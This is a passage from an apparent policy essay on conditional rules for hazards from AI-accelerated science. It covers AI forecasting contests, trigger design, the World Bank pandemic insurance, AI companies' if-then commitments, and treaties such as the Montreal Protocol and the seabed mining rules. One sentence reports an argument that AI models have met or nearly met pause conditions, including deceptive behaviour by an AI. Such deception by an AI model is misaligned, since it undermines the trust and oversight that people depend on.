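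The grant-maker that commissioned Mullins's study concluded that it could learn little from the results. Muehlhauser (2019) explains in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that old forecasts are often too vague to grade, and that forecasters rarely stated how confident they were. One 1964 forecast was for "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000, which could mean a universal vaccine or just several common ones. There is also usually no simple method to compare the forecasts with, so a high score may only show that the questions were easy. The hit rates are therefore a poor guide to how far lawmakers should trust a new forecast.

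### AI forecasters

AI systems have recently become very good at short-range forecasting. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs regular contests between software and people. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20 points.

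According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, when the answer to a question turns out to be yes, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability to the professionals'. A 20-point deficit means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 18 percent less probability than the professionals did. A 0.26-point difference is about a quarter of one percent. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

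In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result from a second test, which compared AI models with people who have exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by such people, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores dated from 2024 and came from individuals who had worked largely alone. This objection applies less to the Metaculus contests, because the professionals answer new questions each season and can discuss them with one another.

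But neither test can show that AI is good at forecasting events a decade away. A typical question in the spring contest asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and all the questions concerned events due within months. Muehlhauser had already pointed out that an earlier tournament for human forecasters revealed little about forecasts of ten years or more, because most of its questions lasted one to six months. In an older project, the psychologist Philip Tetlock did ask about longer periods. He found that experts' accuracy had fallen towards chance by three to five years, though less sharply than people often claim.

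Forecasters can do well over a few months by expecting little to change. Metaculus told its own bots to give extra weight to the status quo, and 67 percent of the yes-or-no questions in the spring resolved to no. If a situation has a 5 percent chance of changing in any three months, a forecast of no change will be right 95 percent of the time over three months, but only 13 percent of the time over ten years. Faster research would make such forecasts even less reliable.

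Long-range forecasters also get much less practice. In the spring contest, developers could learn from 297 scored questions within a few months, whereas a single round of ten-year forecasts takes ten years to check. Forecasters can't estimate the likelihood of a hazard nobody has thought of, but short-range forecasting could still help once someone has identified it. An office could ask every month how likely a laboratory is to complete the next step towards the hazard within six months, and look more closely when that probability rises.

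### Nordmann's objection to speculation

The weak record of long-range forecasts supports the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, who criticised speculation about nanotechnology in *If and Then* (2007). Nordmann noticed that many writers begin with a condition, such as "if machines could copy themselves", and end by demanding that society prepare for the consequences now. Along the way they forget the condition and treat a bare possibility as something that will happen. Nordmann thought this harmful because people have limited attention for ethics, and considering imaginary devices leaves less of it for technologies that already cause problems.

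GAO's assessment team has published about five full assessments a year, so a study of self-replicating materials might replace one on a technology that laboratories already use.

Guston replies that anticipation is meant to build capacity, so a scenario can be useful even if it never comes true. A fire drill is a reasonable comparison, because its organisers don't claim to know where or when a fire will start.

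This is a good defence of exercises that leave a government better able to act, such as by training staff or settling a chain of command. It is less persuasive for exercises that produce only a report. Drills also take time, so an office must still set priorities. It can waste less time by choosing scenarios that prepare it for many hazards. Rehearsing the response to an invented respiratory virus would test laboratories and legal powers that many real outbreaks would require. A detailed study of one hypothetical nanomachine would probably teach officials much less.

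### What an office watching AI-accelerated science would need

Such an office would need to see results before publication. If a hazard gives only a year's warning, the months between an experiment and a journal article could use up much of that time. OTA's board could subpoena documents, but a subpoena helps only if the office already knows which laboratory to ask. Laboratories would instead need a standing duty to report certain kinds of results, much as Winter and Bullock want AI companies to report.

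The office would also need a way to test what it learned. The 1972 law forbade OTA to operate laboratories, pilot plants or test facilities, which was sensible for an office that compared policy options. But the backlogs in the survey by Codreanu and colleagues suggest that AI can now propose hypotheses faster than scientists can test them. Without testing, the office could not reliably tell a dangerous design from a plausible mistake. Contracts with existing secure laboratories would probably be cheaper than a new facility, and would not add another place that handles dangerous organisms. But making a pathogen to find out whether it is dangerous would create the hazard that the office exists to prevent. For the worst cases, the office would have to rely on partial tests, such as checking whether one step of a production method works.

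At OTA's usual pace, an 18-month study of a hazard with one year's warning would appear six months after the harm began. An office could write shorter reports, as GAO does with its explainers, but a short report mostly summarises what experts already know. It would be better to write a full assessment of each hazard class in advance, revise it regularly and keep reviewers on call. When a worrying result appeared, the office would only have to judge how it changed the existing assessment, which might take weeks.

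Access to unpublished results would force the office to do some of its work in secret. The law governing OTA allowed it to withhold material for national security reasons, but outsiders could read and criticise most of what it produced. If the evidence were secret, outsiders would have to trust legislators from both parties to check the work. OTA had a board split evenly between the parties for this purpose, but its opponents still accused it of bias.

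## Rules that take effect when an indicator is reached

An assessment office can report that a hazard is getting closer, but the report alone has no legal effect. With a conditional rule, the legislature votes in advance on what will happen once the evidence arrives. In *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response*, Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan (2025) argue that setting triggers for epidemics in advance lets officials act quickly and gives them some protection from political pressure during a crisis.

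### The parts of a trigger

A rule that takes effect without a new vote needs an indicator, a threshold and a certifier. It must also specify who takes the measurements, which duties start automatically, which wait for a further decision, and when all the duties end. The table sets out an invented rule for benchtop DNA synthesisers, machines that let a laboratory make genetic material instead of ordering it from a supplier.

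| Part | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Indicator | The longest piece of DNA that a machine on sale can make accurately |
| Threshold | A length fixed in the law |
| Who measures | A national standards laboratory, every three months |
| Who certifies | A named official, within 14 days of the laboratory's report |
| What follows automatically | Sellers must register buyers and build in screening for dangerous sequences |
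| What needs a further decision | A ban on sales to private buyers |
| How it switches off | The standards laboratory finds that a safer design has replaced the machines |

The last row, the condition for ending a rule, is easy to forget. Health authorities declare an Ebola outbreak after one laboratory-confirmed case and typically declare it over after 42 days without a new linked case. Unlike outbreaks, technological capabilities seldom recede. Machines that can make long pieces of DNA will not lose that ability, so a rule that lapsed when the indicator fell below its threshold would in practice be permanent. Such a rule needs a different ending condition, such as proof that a safeguard works.

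According to Madhav and colleagues, a good trigger is simple, transparent, objective, verifiable and agreed beforehand. They are wary of triggers that depend on an official declaration of emergency, because officials weigh politics and economics along with the evidence. An agency might also become more willing to declare an emergency if doing so brought it money.

### Guided discretion in banking

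Bank regulators combine a fixed indicator with human judgement. After the 2008 financial crisis, they introduced the *countercyclical capital buffer*, extra capital that banks must hold when lending grows dangerously fast. The main indicator is the credit-to-GDP gap, which measures how far the ratio of credit to national output has risen above its long-term trend. Regulators can release the buffer in a downturn so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending.

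The gap guides the decision on the buffer, but each national authority makes that decision. Under guidance from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the authority judges whether credit growth is excessive and sets the buffer between zero and 2.5 percent of a bank's risk-weighted assets. It should also be ready to release the buffer promptly when trouble comes. This arrangement is called *guided discretion*. Mehta (2026), who proposes similar buffers for AI companies in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, argues that when the reference number is public, the authority has to explain its decision but still makes that decision itself.

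The COVID-19 downturn was the first in which regulators widely used the buffer, according to Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer (2020), who reviewed the arrangements in 33 countries. Yet many countries had no buffer to release. According to the International Monetary Fund's *Rethinking Macroprudential Capital Buffers*, regulators had typically built up buffers only when the credit gap showed excessive lending, and the gap can stay negative for long periods. An indicator of lending could hardly have warned of a pandemic, which does not start with a lending boom. Authorities were free to consider more than the credit gap, but many did not.

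Regulators have since come to rely somewhat less on waiting for a signal. The Basel Committee (2024), which sets international banking standards, reported that more countries were choosing to keep a buffer above zero even when risks were neither low nor high. Authorities that did so have found it helpful, according to the BIS's *Newsletter on positive cycle-neutral countercyclical capital buffer rates*. In effect, they made part of a conditional measure permanent because they doubted the signal would come in time.

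Automatic triggers suit measures that officials can easily reverse, but measures that would do lasting damage if the alarm were false are better left to a named authority. Mehta proposes a mixture in which recent measurements set the ordinary level of safeguards and a dangerous result in a preselected test tightens them immediately.

### How early the threshold has to be

Suppose that serious harm becomes possible when an indicator reaches a level D, and that the indicator doubles every d months. Between the moment it crosses the threshold T and the moment an enforced measure is in place, R months pass. This includes the time needed to measure and certify. During those months the indicator doubles R/d times, so it ends up at T × 2^(R/d). That figure must not exceed D, which gives the *lead-time condition*:

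T ≤ D × 2^(−R/d)

The table shows the highest safe threshold when danger begins at 1,000.

| Indicator doubles every | R = 24 months | R = 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 250 | 707 |
| 6 months | 62.5 | 500 |
| 3 months | about 4 | 250 |

If growth becomes four times faster and the government still needs two years to respond, the threshold has to fall from 250 to about 4. If the government cuts its response time to six months, the threshold can stay at 250. Preparation therefore lets lawmakers wait for much stronger evidence before the rule takes effect.

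A fixed threshold can become too high if research speeds up. Suppose a measure takes two years to put in place and is needed by the time an indicator reaches 1,000. A legislature sets the threshold at 250 because the indicator has been doubling every year. If AI then speeds up the field and the indicator starts doubling every three months, it will go from 250 to 1,000 in six months, and the measure will arrive 18 months too late. A law could avoid this by applying as soon as the indicator, at its latest measured growth rate, would reach 1,000 within two years. The threshold would then fall automatically as research accelerated. But the certifier would have to make a forecast, and anyone who disliked the result could dispute it.

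Very low thresholds also cause problems. A level of 4 on a scale where danger begins at 1,000 may be hard to tell from ordinary research or measurement error, so the rule will often take effect unnecessarily.

### False alarms and misses

How many false alarms to accept depends on what they cost. Let p be the probability that the hazard is real before any signal arrives. The *likelihood ratio* of a signal is how many times more likely the signal is if the hazard is real than if it is not. Multiplying the original odds, p/(1−p), by this ratio gives the new odds. The government should act when the new odds, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. Rearranged, the rule is to act when

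likelihood ratio > (1−p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss)

If the hazard has a 1 percent chance of being real and a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, the right-hand side is 99 × 1/1,000, or about 0.1. A signal that carries no information has a ratio of 1, which is already above 0.1, so the government should act before it has any signal. It should stop only on evidence that is at least ten times more likely if the hazard is not real than if it is.

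Triggers are useful for expensive measures. If a false alarm causes a loss of 100 units and a miss causes a loss of 1,000, the government should wait for a signal that is at least 9.9 times more likely with a real hazard than without one. If a false alarm causes a loss of only 10, the required ratio falls to 0.99, so acting and waiting are almost equally good even without a signal. A sensible law would therefore impose reporting duties and screening immediately and reserve triggers for steps such as closing laboratories.

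The formula assumes that acting in time prevents all the harm. If it prevents only half, the required ratio doubles. The formula also treats each alarm separately, but after two false alarms, people may ignore a third order to close laboratories. Its greatest weakness is that the probability p is hard to estimate. Insurers can test a trigger against records of past hurricanes, but no such records exist for outbreaks of an undiscovered pathogen. If the true probability is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the required ratio in the first example rises from 0.1 to 1.0, and the case for permanent measures becomes marginal.

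### The Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility

Between 2017 and 2020, the World Bank tried an automatic trigger for epidemic funding. Its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility was meant to have money ready for the world's poorest countries before the next outbreak. Donors had been slow to pay for the response to the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa. *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back* (Clarke, 2020) cites evidence that a response one month faster could have prevented more than half of the cases in Sierra Leone.

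It had two parts. A cash window held donors' money, which a steering body could spend at its discretion. The insurance window offered up to $425 million from private investors and insurers, in two classes. Class A, worth $275 million, covered pandemic influenza and coronaviruses. Class B, worth $150 million, covered coronaviruses, filoviruses such as Ebola, and three other diseases. Investors who bought the bonds earned interest and a premium, but could lose their money if an outbreak met the conditions.

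For a coronavirus, the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists these conditions, all of which had to hold together:

- at least 250 cases
- at least 250 deaths in countries that borrow from the World Bank
- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began
- laboratory confirmation of more than 20 percent of cases
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries
- exponential growth of cases in the borrowing countries, as calculated by the risk-modelling company AIR Worldwide

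The insurance paid nothing in the first large emergency, an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo from 2018 to 2020. The facility's designers had intended the insurance for epidemics in several countries, and this one stayed almost entirely within the country. Four people died in Uganda after a family crossed the border for treatment. The cash window, however, gave $50 million for this epidemic in 2019, after giving $11.4 million for an earlier Congolese outbreak in 2018.

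Madhav and colleagues argue that the trigger worked as intended and that critics should have objected to the choice of covered events instead. This is fair to the engineers, but it would not have helped anyone in the Congo. The numbers in a trigger matter less than the definition of the event, and the designers had based their definition on the last epidemic, which had crossed borders.

COVID-19 met the growth condition on 31 March 2020. AIR Worldwide needed two weeks of data to establish this. On 17 April, five weeks after the World Health Organization had called COVID-19 a pandemic, it reported that the outbreak had met every condition. The payout was $195.84 million, all of Class B and a sixth of Class A, which was the most the contracts allowed for a coronavirus. The steering body allocated the money on 27 April to 64 countries, in grants of $1 million to $15 million, and all of it had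 reached them by 30 September. Donors had paid $107.2 million in premiums.

Clarke thinks the payment came too late because the designers had preferred certainty to speed. The World Bank points out that the eligible countries had only 4,653 recorded cases when the insurance paid, or 0.62 percent of the world total. But Meenan notes in *The future of pandemic financing* that those cases came from 59 countries, so signs of a severe international crisis had been visible much earlier. The 12-week wait was especially harmful because an outbreak that doubles every week grows about 4,000-fold in that time.

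Meenan blames the growth condition for much of the delay and most of the complexity. Early case counts are erratic, so the calculation needed a long run of data and several steps of cleaning and smoothing. He adds that the insurance might not have paid for COVID-19 at all if the pattern of reports had been slightly different. It is not clear why the designers included the condition. Madhav and colleagues suspect that sceptical investors wanted proof that an outbreak was still getting worse. Meenan doubts that investors asked for the condition and suggests that it reduced premiums by making payouts rarer.

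Either explanation is a warning for lawmakers. The people a rule would burden have a reason to ask for one more condition, and each request may sound reasonable. But a rule that requires six independent conditions, each met in 95 percent of real emergencies, would take effect in only 74 percent of them. Real conditions are not independent, but adding more of them still means fewer false alarms and more missed emergencies.

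Clarke would have preferred a simpler trigger that paid out more often for smaller outbreaks, even though it would have needed more funding. The false-alarm calculation supports this, since an unnecessary grant costs little compared with an epidemic that spreads. A faster trigger alone would not have removed most of the delay in payment, because confirming the growth condition and activating the insurance took 17 days, and transferring the money then took up to five months.

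The World Bank let the insurance expire in July 2020 and closed the facility the following April. The facility was still of some use, because the Bank's ordinary crisis fund had taken an average of 398 days to release any money, according to Clarke. The experience is better evidence about how to design triggers than about whether to have them. It also concerns grants, which recipients welcome, whereas a rule that closes laboratories would face opposition at every step.

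### If-then commitments

Some AI companies have tried triggers that restrict their own work, called *if-then commitments*. The company promises that if an AI model has a certain dangerous ability, certain safeguards will be in place. If the safeguards are not ready, the company delays its work until they are. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, described it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

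His main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The rule would take effect if a model could advise someone without relevant expertise well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He suggests defining "substantial" as more than 10 percent for a person with a college education, about $50,000 and six months. The company could then release the model only if determined users would reliably fail to get such advice from it. The company would also have to protect the model's files against theft by terrorists.

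Nobody can measure that condition directly, because the ideal experiment would have people try to build and release the weapon. Researchers could set volunteers similar tasks with a harmless organism, but this is slow and expensive. Most tests consist of questions about biology or chemistry. Answering these is easier than advising a real project, so a high score is weak evidence that a model could advise one, though a low score is reassuring. Karnofsky therefore recommends a safety margin, with safeguards starting when tests suggest that the ability is near. The lead-time condition is one way to work out how wide the margin should be.

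He also saw a political advantage. People who expect the danger soon and people who never expect it can accept the same commitment, because the second group believes it will require little of them beyond the tests. Such an agreement may be fragile, however, because the sceptics do not expect to have to act on it and may withdraw their support when the threshold gets close.

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. Under this policy, Anthropic activated stricter safeguards in May 2025 for models that might help with biological or chemical weapons, although it was unsure whether the models had crossed the threshold. Governments have borrowed part of the idea, and laws in California, New York and the European Union now require leading developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks.

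In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The company explained that the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

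In this case, the lead-time condition failed because measuring took longer than the technology took to change. To fix this, researchers would need faster tests or permission to act on weak evidence, since a better threshold alone would not be enough.

Besides being ambiguous, the thresholds gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that crossing a threshold could have obliged the company to take very burdensome measures or even pause. Anthropic also argued that a company that paused alone would fall behind less careful competitors. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still has a separate section for industry recommendations. Williams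 and Freund disliked the change at first, but came to prefer that the company be honest about its limits rather than make a promise it would not have kept.

On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that a company has not committed itself to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky, who wrote the post and led the revision, replied that he had always expected such policies to change greatly and to matter mainly by leading to regulation, but that political support for regulation had fallen short. He also notes in the post that earlier versions let the company weaken key commitments if its competitors did not make similar ones.

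The objection seems right about triggers. The company chose the threshold, measured the indicator, certified the result and bore the cost, and it could rewrite the rule. This arrangement produced safeguards at a reasonable cost but could not guarantee a pause. The episode is weaker evidence about statutes, which the regulated company cannot repeal, and treaties, which no single party can amend.

### Contingent statutes

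A *contingent statute* puts the same structure into law. Skladany, a law professor at Penn State, argues in *Adaptive AI Laws* that voluntary commitments fall short because they do not bind every company, carry no penalties and leave private firms to decide how much safety is enough. Skladany proposes that legislators instead pass laws now for several possible futures and let events determine which provisions apply. For example, a law could increase unemployment benefits if AI destroyed jobs and improve sick leave if it created them.

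Skladany combines decision trees, which assign different rules to different outcomes; sliding scales, which tighten a rule gradually; and triggers, which switch a rule on at a fixed point. In the example closest to new pathogens, AI proposes biological agents and people in laboratories choose which ones to make. Skladany suggests that legislators might ban fully automating this work beyond a certain point.

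Companies would know in advance what the law would require, and legislators would not have to guess which future was coming, though they would still have to describe each possible one. Skladany does not say what threshold would trigger the rule for automated laboratories or who would decide that it had been reached, and those are the difficult parts of the rule. A decision tree with ten yes-or-no indicators also has 1,024 possible combinations, too many for a legislature to realistically write a response to each. It would do better to pass a few independent rules, each with its own trigger. A proposal for evidence-based AI policy, as described by Transformer, would map conditions to candidate responses without making them automatic.

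In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse propose a marker with a more modest purpose, the automation of half of machine-learning researchers' labour. It is meant to address the problem of "boiling the frog", in which each advance is so small that people never agree that anything serious has begun. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* suggests that this has already happened. It lists conditions for a pause that somebody might have written in 2020, such as deceptive behaviour by an AI, and argues that AI models have since met or nearly met all of them. Anyone who writes the list afterwards can choose conditions that fit, so this is weak evidence about what people would have agreed to, but it is still a good argument for writing conditions down early.

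A legal rule that took effect when AI did half of research work would probably come too late. Suppose that human effort stays level while AI's contribution grows 25-fold a year, the rate that MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate for the AI population. A year before AI reached half, it would have done only about 4 percent of the work. A government that needed a year to respond would therefore have to set its threshold at about 4 percent. It would also have to decide whether to measure AI's share by hours, tasks or results. Anthropic used a related threshold, whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher, but switched in 2026 to one based on the speed of AI progress.

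### Gaming and disputes over certification

People change their behaviour when a number has consequences. Banks, for example, can reduce the capital they must hold by choosing favourable assumptions in their own risk models. Regulators responded by requiring that the risk-weighted assets a bank calculates with its own models be at least 72.5 percent of the figure from a standard method. A laboratory regulator could likewise require a standard test alongside the laboratory's own assessment.

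Mehta also favours thresholds that move with the industry, because it is harder for companies to time releases around them. That may work for banks and AI companies, which employ people to follow such rules. But a moving threshold is harder to understand and check, and the pandemic insurance had the same faults. For a rule that covers thousands of small laboratories, a fixed threshold with independent inspections is probably better.

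The incentive to look for danger depends on what happens to whoever finds it. Insurance that pays after confirmed cases gives a country a reason to improve its testing, although it could also tempt a government to delay control measures until the payout. Restrictions on whoever reports a danger discourage testing and prompt reporting. South Africa, for example, suffered for being the first to detect and report the omicron variant of COVID-19. Similarly, if a law closed only the laboratory that reported an alarming result, other laboratories would have reason not to run the test. The law should instead impose duties on every laboratory doing similar work, and the one that reports should not be worse off than the rest.

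Honest people can also disagree about whether an event has met a condition. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers and policyholders went to court over whether the two aircraft hitting the World Trade Center counted as one event or two, with large sums at stake. Such a dispute is dangerous in an emergency. A law can limit it by giving the certifier a deadline and stating what happens if the certifier misses it.

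That default may matter more than the threshold. In Anthropic's case, the evidence could not establish either safety or danger, so a rule that required proof of danger would not have taken effect, while a rule that applied until someone proved safety would have. The false-alarm calculation helps to choose between these rules. If a safeguard against catastrophic harm would do little harm when the alarm is false, those who say there is no danger should have to prove it. Before closing an entire field for a long time, it is reasonable to ask for evidence of danger.

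### Hazards that give no gradual signal

These rules work best when an indicator rises steadily towards danger, but some hazards arrive in a single step. For example, a team may show that a modified virus spreads easily between mammals, when nobody knew the day before that this was possible. Such a result has no doubling time, and a threshold of 4 is no better than one of 250.

A legislature can use a yes-or-no condition instead. A single confirmed case already triggers Ebola rules. Madhav and colleagues suggest that such conditions suit the earliest stage of an outbreak, when counts are unreliable. For a new respiratory virus, the condition might be sustained transmission between people. Testing sewage could reveal a dangerous pathogen before hospitals recognised it. For laboratory research, the equivalent would be a confirmed result of a kind described in the law, reported before publication.

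Another possibility is to measure an underlying factor that changes gradually, such as the cost of making a virus from its genetic sequence or the number of laboratories able to do it. These numbers cannot predict a particular discovery, but they indicate how many people could exploit one. They would be more useful for deciding when to license equipment than for detecting an emergency.

When a rule depends on a yes-or-no condition, the response time has to be shorter than the warning time. If the first sign is an outbreak spreading in several cities, a trigger can still release money and vaccines, but only measures already in force could have prevented the outbreak.

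## Conditional agreements negotiated between states in advance

Even with excellent conditional rules for its own laboratories, a country can be at risk from a pathogen made abroad. Rules that apply across borders require treaties, and diplomats have sometimes settled a treaty's conditions, deadlines and default outcomes long before anyone needed them.

### Why early bargains are easier to make than to keep

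States may agree more readily when none of them knows who will gain, which political scientists call a *veil of uncertainty*. Suppose two states are racing to develop the same technology. Without a treaty, the winner gains 80 units and the loser, which faces a stronger rival, loses 20. A treaty that shares the benefits and limits dangerous uses gives the winner 50 and the loser 40. If both think they have an even chance of winning, each expects 45 units with the treaty and 30 without it, so both sign.

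In this invented example, a state that puts its own chance of winning above two-thirds expects to do better without the treaty. Two overconfident states could both refuse to sign, even though their chances of winning cannot both be that high.

Different expectations can also help states agree. Braeuninger and Koenig (2000) point to an earlier study by James Sebenius of the financial terms for deep-seabed mining, which considered differences in states' probability estimates and attitudes to risk. A government that doubts mining will ever be very profitable can accept a high tax on large profits, while one that expects large profits welcomes the tax. However, the first government's commitment to the tax isn't tested until large profits arrive.

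Once the technology exists, the winner in the example gains 30 by leaving the treaty. It will stay only if it would lose more than that through reduced trade, retaliation or damage to its reputation. But the two states together receive 90 with the treaty and 60 without it, so the loser could give the winner 30 to stay and still be better off than with no treaty. The states will therefore probably renegotiate on the winner's terms.

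### The Montreal Protocol

A *framework treaty* commits its members to cooperate and leaves most specific duties to later protocols. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which governments adopted in March 1985, provided for research and regular meetings but did not limit any chemical. Two months later, British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. By September 1987 governments had agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans.

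Cutting by half turned out to be too little, and the protocol's *adjustment procedure* made it easier to go further. Members can tighten the limits on any chemical the protocol already covers. They try to reach consensus, and if that fails they can decide by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the richer and the developing countries. The new limit binds every member six months after the official notice, and no parliament has to ratify it.

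New chemicals need an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Countries meeting in London in June 1990 adopted both adjustments and an amendment. The adjustments, which turned the halving of CFCs into a complete phase-out by 2000, took effect after about eight months. The amendment, which added further chemicals, took more than two years. Under a treaty on dangerous biology with the same design, countries could quickly tighten the rules for listed organisms, but a new kind of organism would go through the slow procedure unless the original list was broad enough to cover it.

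The Montreal Protocol is the best evidence that states will accept binding changes without ratifying each one, but it is weaker evidence about rules for technologies that do not exist yet. CFCs had been on sale for half a century, a few companies made most of them, and substitutes were close to available. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, which made staying out expensive.

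### Waiting for enough members

Few governments want to accept a burdensome limit that doesn't bind their competitors. A treaty can address this concern by taking effect only when enough states have joined. The Montreal Protocol, for example, needed ratification by 11 states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controlled.

When a treaty takes effect only after enough states ratify it, the last states needed have a great deal of power. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases required ratification by industrialised countries that accounted for at least 55 percent of that group's 1990 emissions. After the United States refused to ratify in 2001, the others could not reach 55 percent without Russia. The protocol took effect only in 2005, more than seven years after its adoption.

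The United Nations' *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994), which revised the rules for seabed mining, offers a partial solution. To enter into force, it needed 40 states to join, including at least seven that had invested early in seabed mining, five of them developed countries. It met these conditions and entered into force in July 1996, but governments could apply it provisionally from 16 November 1994, less than four months after its adoption. The provisional period would have ended in November 1998 if too few of the investing states had joined, so those states could not benefit from it indefinitely without committing themselves.

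### The snapback of sanctions on Iran

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from United Nations sanctions. If Iran broke the deal, restoring the sanctions would normally have required a new Security Council resolution, which Russia or China could veto. Resolution 2231 instead created a mechanism that diplomats called *snapback*. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council of a serious breach, and the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that vote, so any participant with a veto could restore the sanctions on its own.

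The United States tried to use the Iran nuclear deal's snapback provision to restore UN sanctions in 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Most Security Council members replied that the United States was no longer a participant. Britain, France and Germany gave notice under the same provision on 28 August 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four of 15 votes, and the sanctions returned a month after the notice.

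The procedure worked as designed, and it was fast because the old sanctions needed no drafting. But the three governments started the 30-day process six years after Iran first exceeded its limit on enriched uranium, in July 2019. Their power to start it would have expired on 18 October 2025, which probably explains the timing better than any single breach. Iran, Russia and China called the move invalid, and although the procedure prevented a veto, it could not make them enforce the sanctions. It also did not bring back the inspectors, who had by then lost track of Iran's enriched uranium.

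A treaty on dangerous research could suspend work by default after a serious accident. For example, permission for a class of experiments might lapse 30 days after any member reported one, unless the members voted to renew it.

### The pandemic emergency level

The International Health Regulations, which bind most of the world's countries, used to provide for only one level of global alarm. Amendments of June 2024 added a higher one, the *pandemic emergency*. The head of the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare it, after hearing an expert committee, for a communicable disease that meets four conditions:

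- it has spread widely across several countries, or there is a high risk that it will
- it exceeds those countries' capacity to respond, or threatens to
- it causes or threatens substantial social or economic disruption
- it requires rapid and coordinated international action

Since a high risk is enough to meet the first three conditions, the WHO does not have to wait for the damage. In this respect the definition is better than the pandemic insurance trigger, which required months of deaths. The amendments also took effect quickly, in September 2025, because they bind every country that does not reject them by a deadline, though the United States did reject them.

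The declaration obliges governments to do little, since the WHO's recommendations are not binding. In May 2025, the World Health Assembly adopted a separate treaty with a larger commitment, the WHO Pandemic Agreement. Under it, participating manufacturers would give the WHO rapid access in a pandemic emergency to a target of 20 percent of their vaccines, drugs and tests as they made them, at least half of it as a donation.

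That promise depends on an annex about how countries share pathogen samples and what they receive in return. The agreement opens for signature only after the Assembly adopts the annex, and then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. It was not in force in late 2026, so an alarm would not yet trigger the supplies that were supposed to follow it.

The annex is hard to negotiate partly because governments can already guess how its terms would affect them. They don't know where the next pandemic will start, but they do know whether they have a large vaccine industry.

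### Rules for seabed mining before there was any

Deep-seabed mining is the longest test of rules written before an industry existed. Parts of the Pacific floor have nodules rich in nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea declared the seabed beyond national jurisdiction to be the common heritage of mankind. Its Part XI created the International Seabed Authority to control mining there, and a company called the Enterprise to mine on the Authority's behalf.

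One of its rules relies on uncertainty by design. An applicant must propose a site big enough for two mines and divide it into halves of equal estimated value. The Authority then reserves one half for the Enterprise or developing countries. Since the applicant does not know which half it will keep, it has good reason to divide the site fairly.

Other parts of the bargain were less evenly balanced. Part XI limited production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land, and obliged mining companies to share technology. *The 1994 Agreement and the Convention* recounts that President Reagan refused to sign the convention because of Part XI. Nobody had mined the seabed commercially, but governments already knew whose companies had the technology and the money, so they were much less uncertain about who would benefit than the absence of an industry might suggest.

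By 1990, according to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI*, commercial mining was no longer expected until the next century and governments had become more favourable to markets. The Secretary-General convened 15 meetings over four years to find terms that the industrialised countries could accept. The resulting 1994 agreement removed the production limits, the compulsory transfer of technology and the duty to pay for the Enterprise's first mine. It also let the institutions grow only as they were needed. For example, the Authority's secretariat does the Enterprise's work until the Council receives an application for a joint venture with the Enterprise or another body gets the first approved mining plan. The Council must then consider whether the Enterprise should operate independently.

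The states most able to mine set the terms of this renegotiation, much as the two-state example would predict. It also succeeded when the profits looked most distant, which fits the theory of the veil. Another cause was that the convention was about to enter into force without most of the industrialised world, which gave the talks some urgency.

The negotiators avoided some difficult questions. They thought it neither necessary nor prudent to write detailed new rules on production limits, compensation to land-based producers and the financial terms of contracts, so they settled for general principles. They also misjudged which issues would be disputed, despite decades of warning that an industry might come. They dropped environmental protection from their list of disputes because it was no longer controversial, but it is now one of the most controversial subjects before the Authority.

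### The two-year rule

The 1994 agreement also set a deadline for the rules. If a state whose company intends to apply for a mining licence asks the Authority's 36-member Council to finish them, the Council must do so within two years. If the Council misses the deadline and an application is pending, it must "consider and provisionally approve" the application under whatever general principles exist.

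Nauru, a small Pacific island state, made this request on 25 June 2021 (Blanchard 2021, *Nauru and Deep-Sea Minerals Exploitation*). It was sponsoring Nauru Ocean Resources, a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. The deadline passed on 9 July 2023 with no rules adopted. Singh (2023) argued in *A "Deadline" Expires* that the Council needed to discuss what it would do if a company applied anyway. Lawyers disagreed about whether the Council could still refuse an application. The question remains untested because no company has applied to the Authority for a licence to mine.

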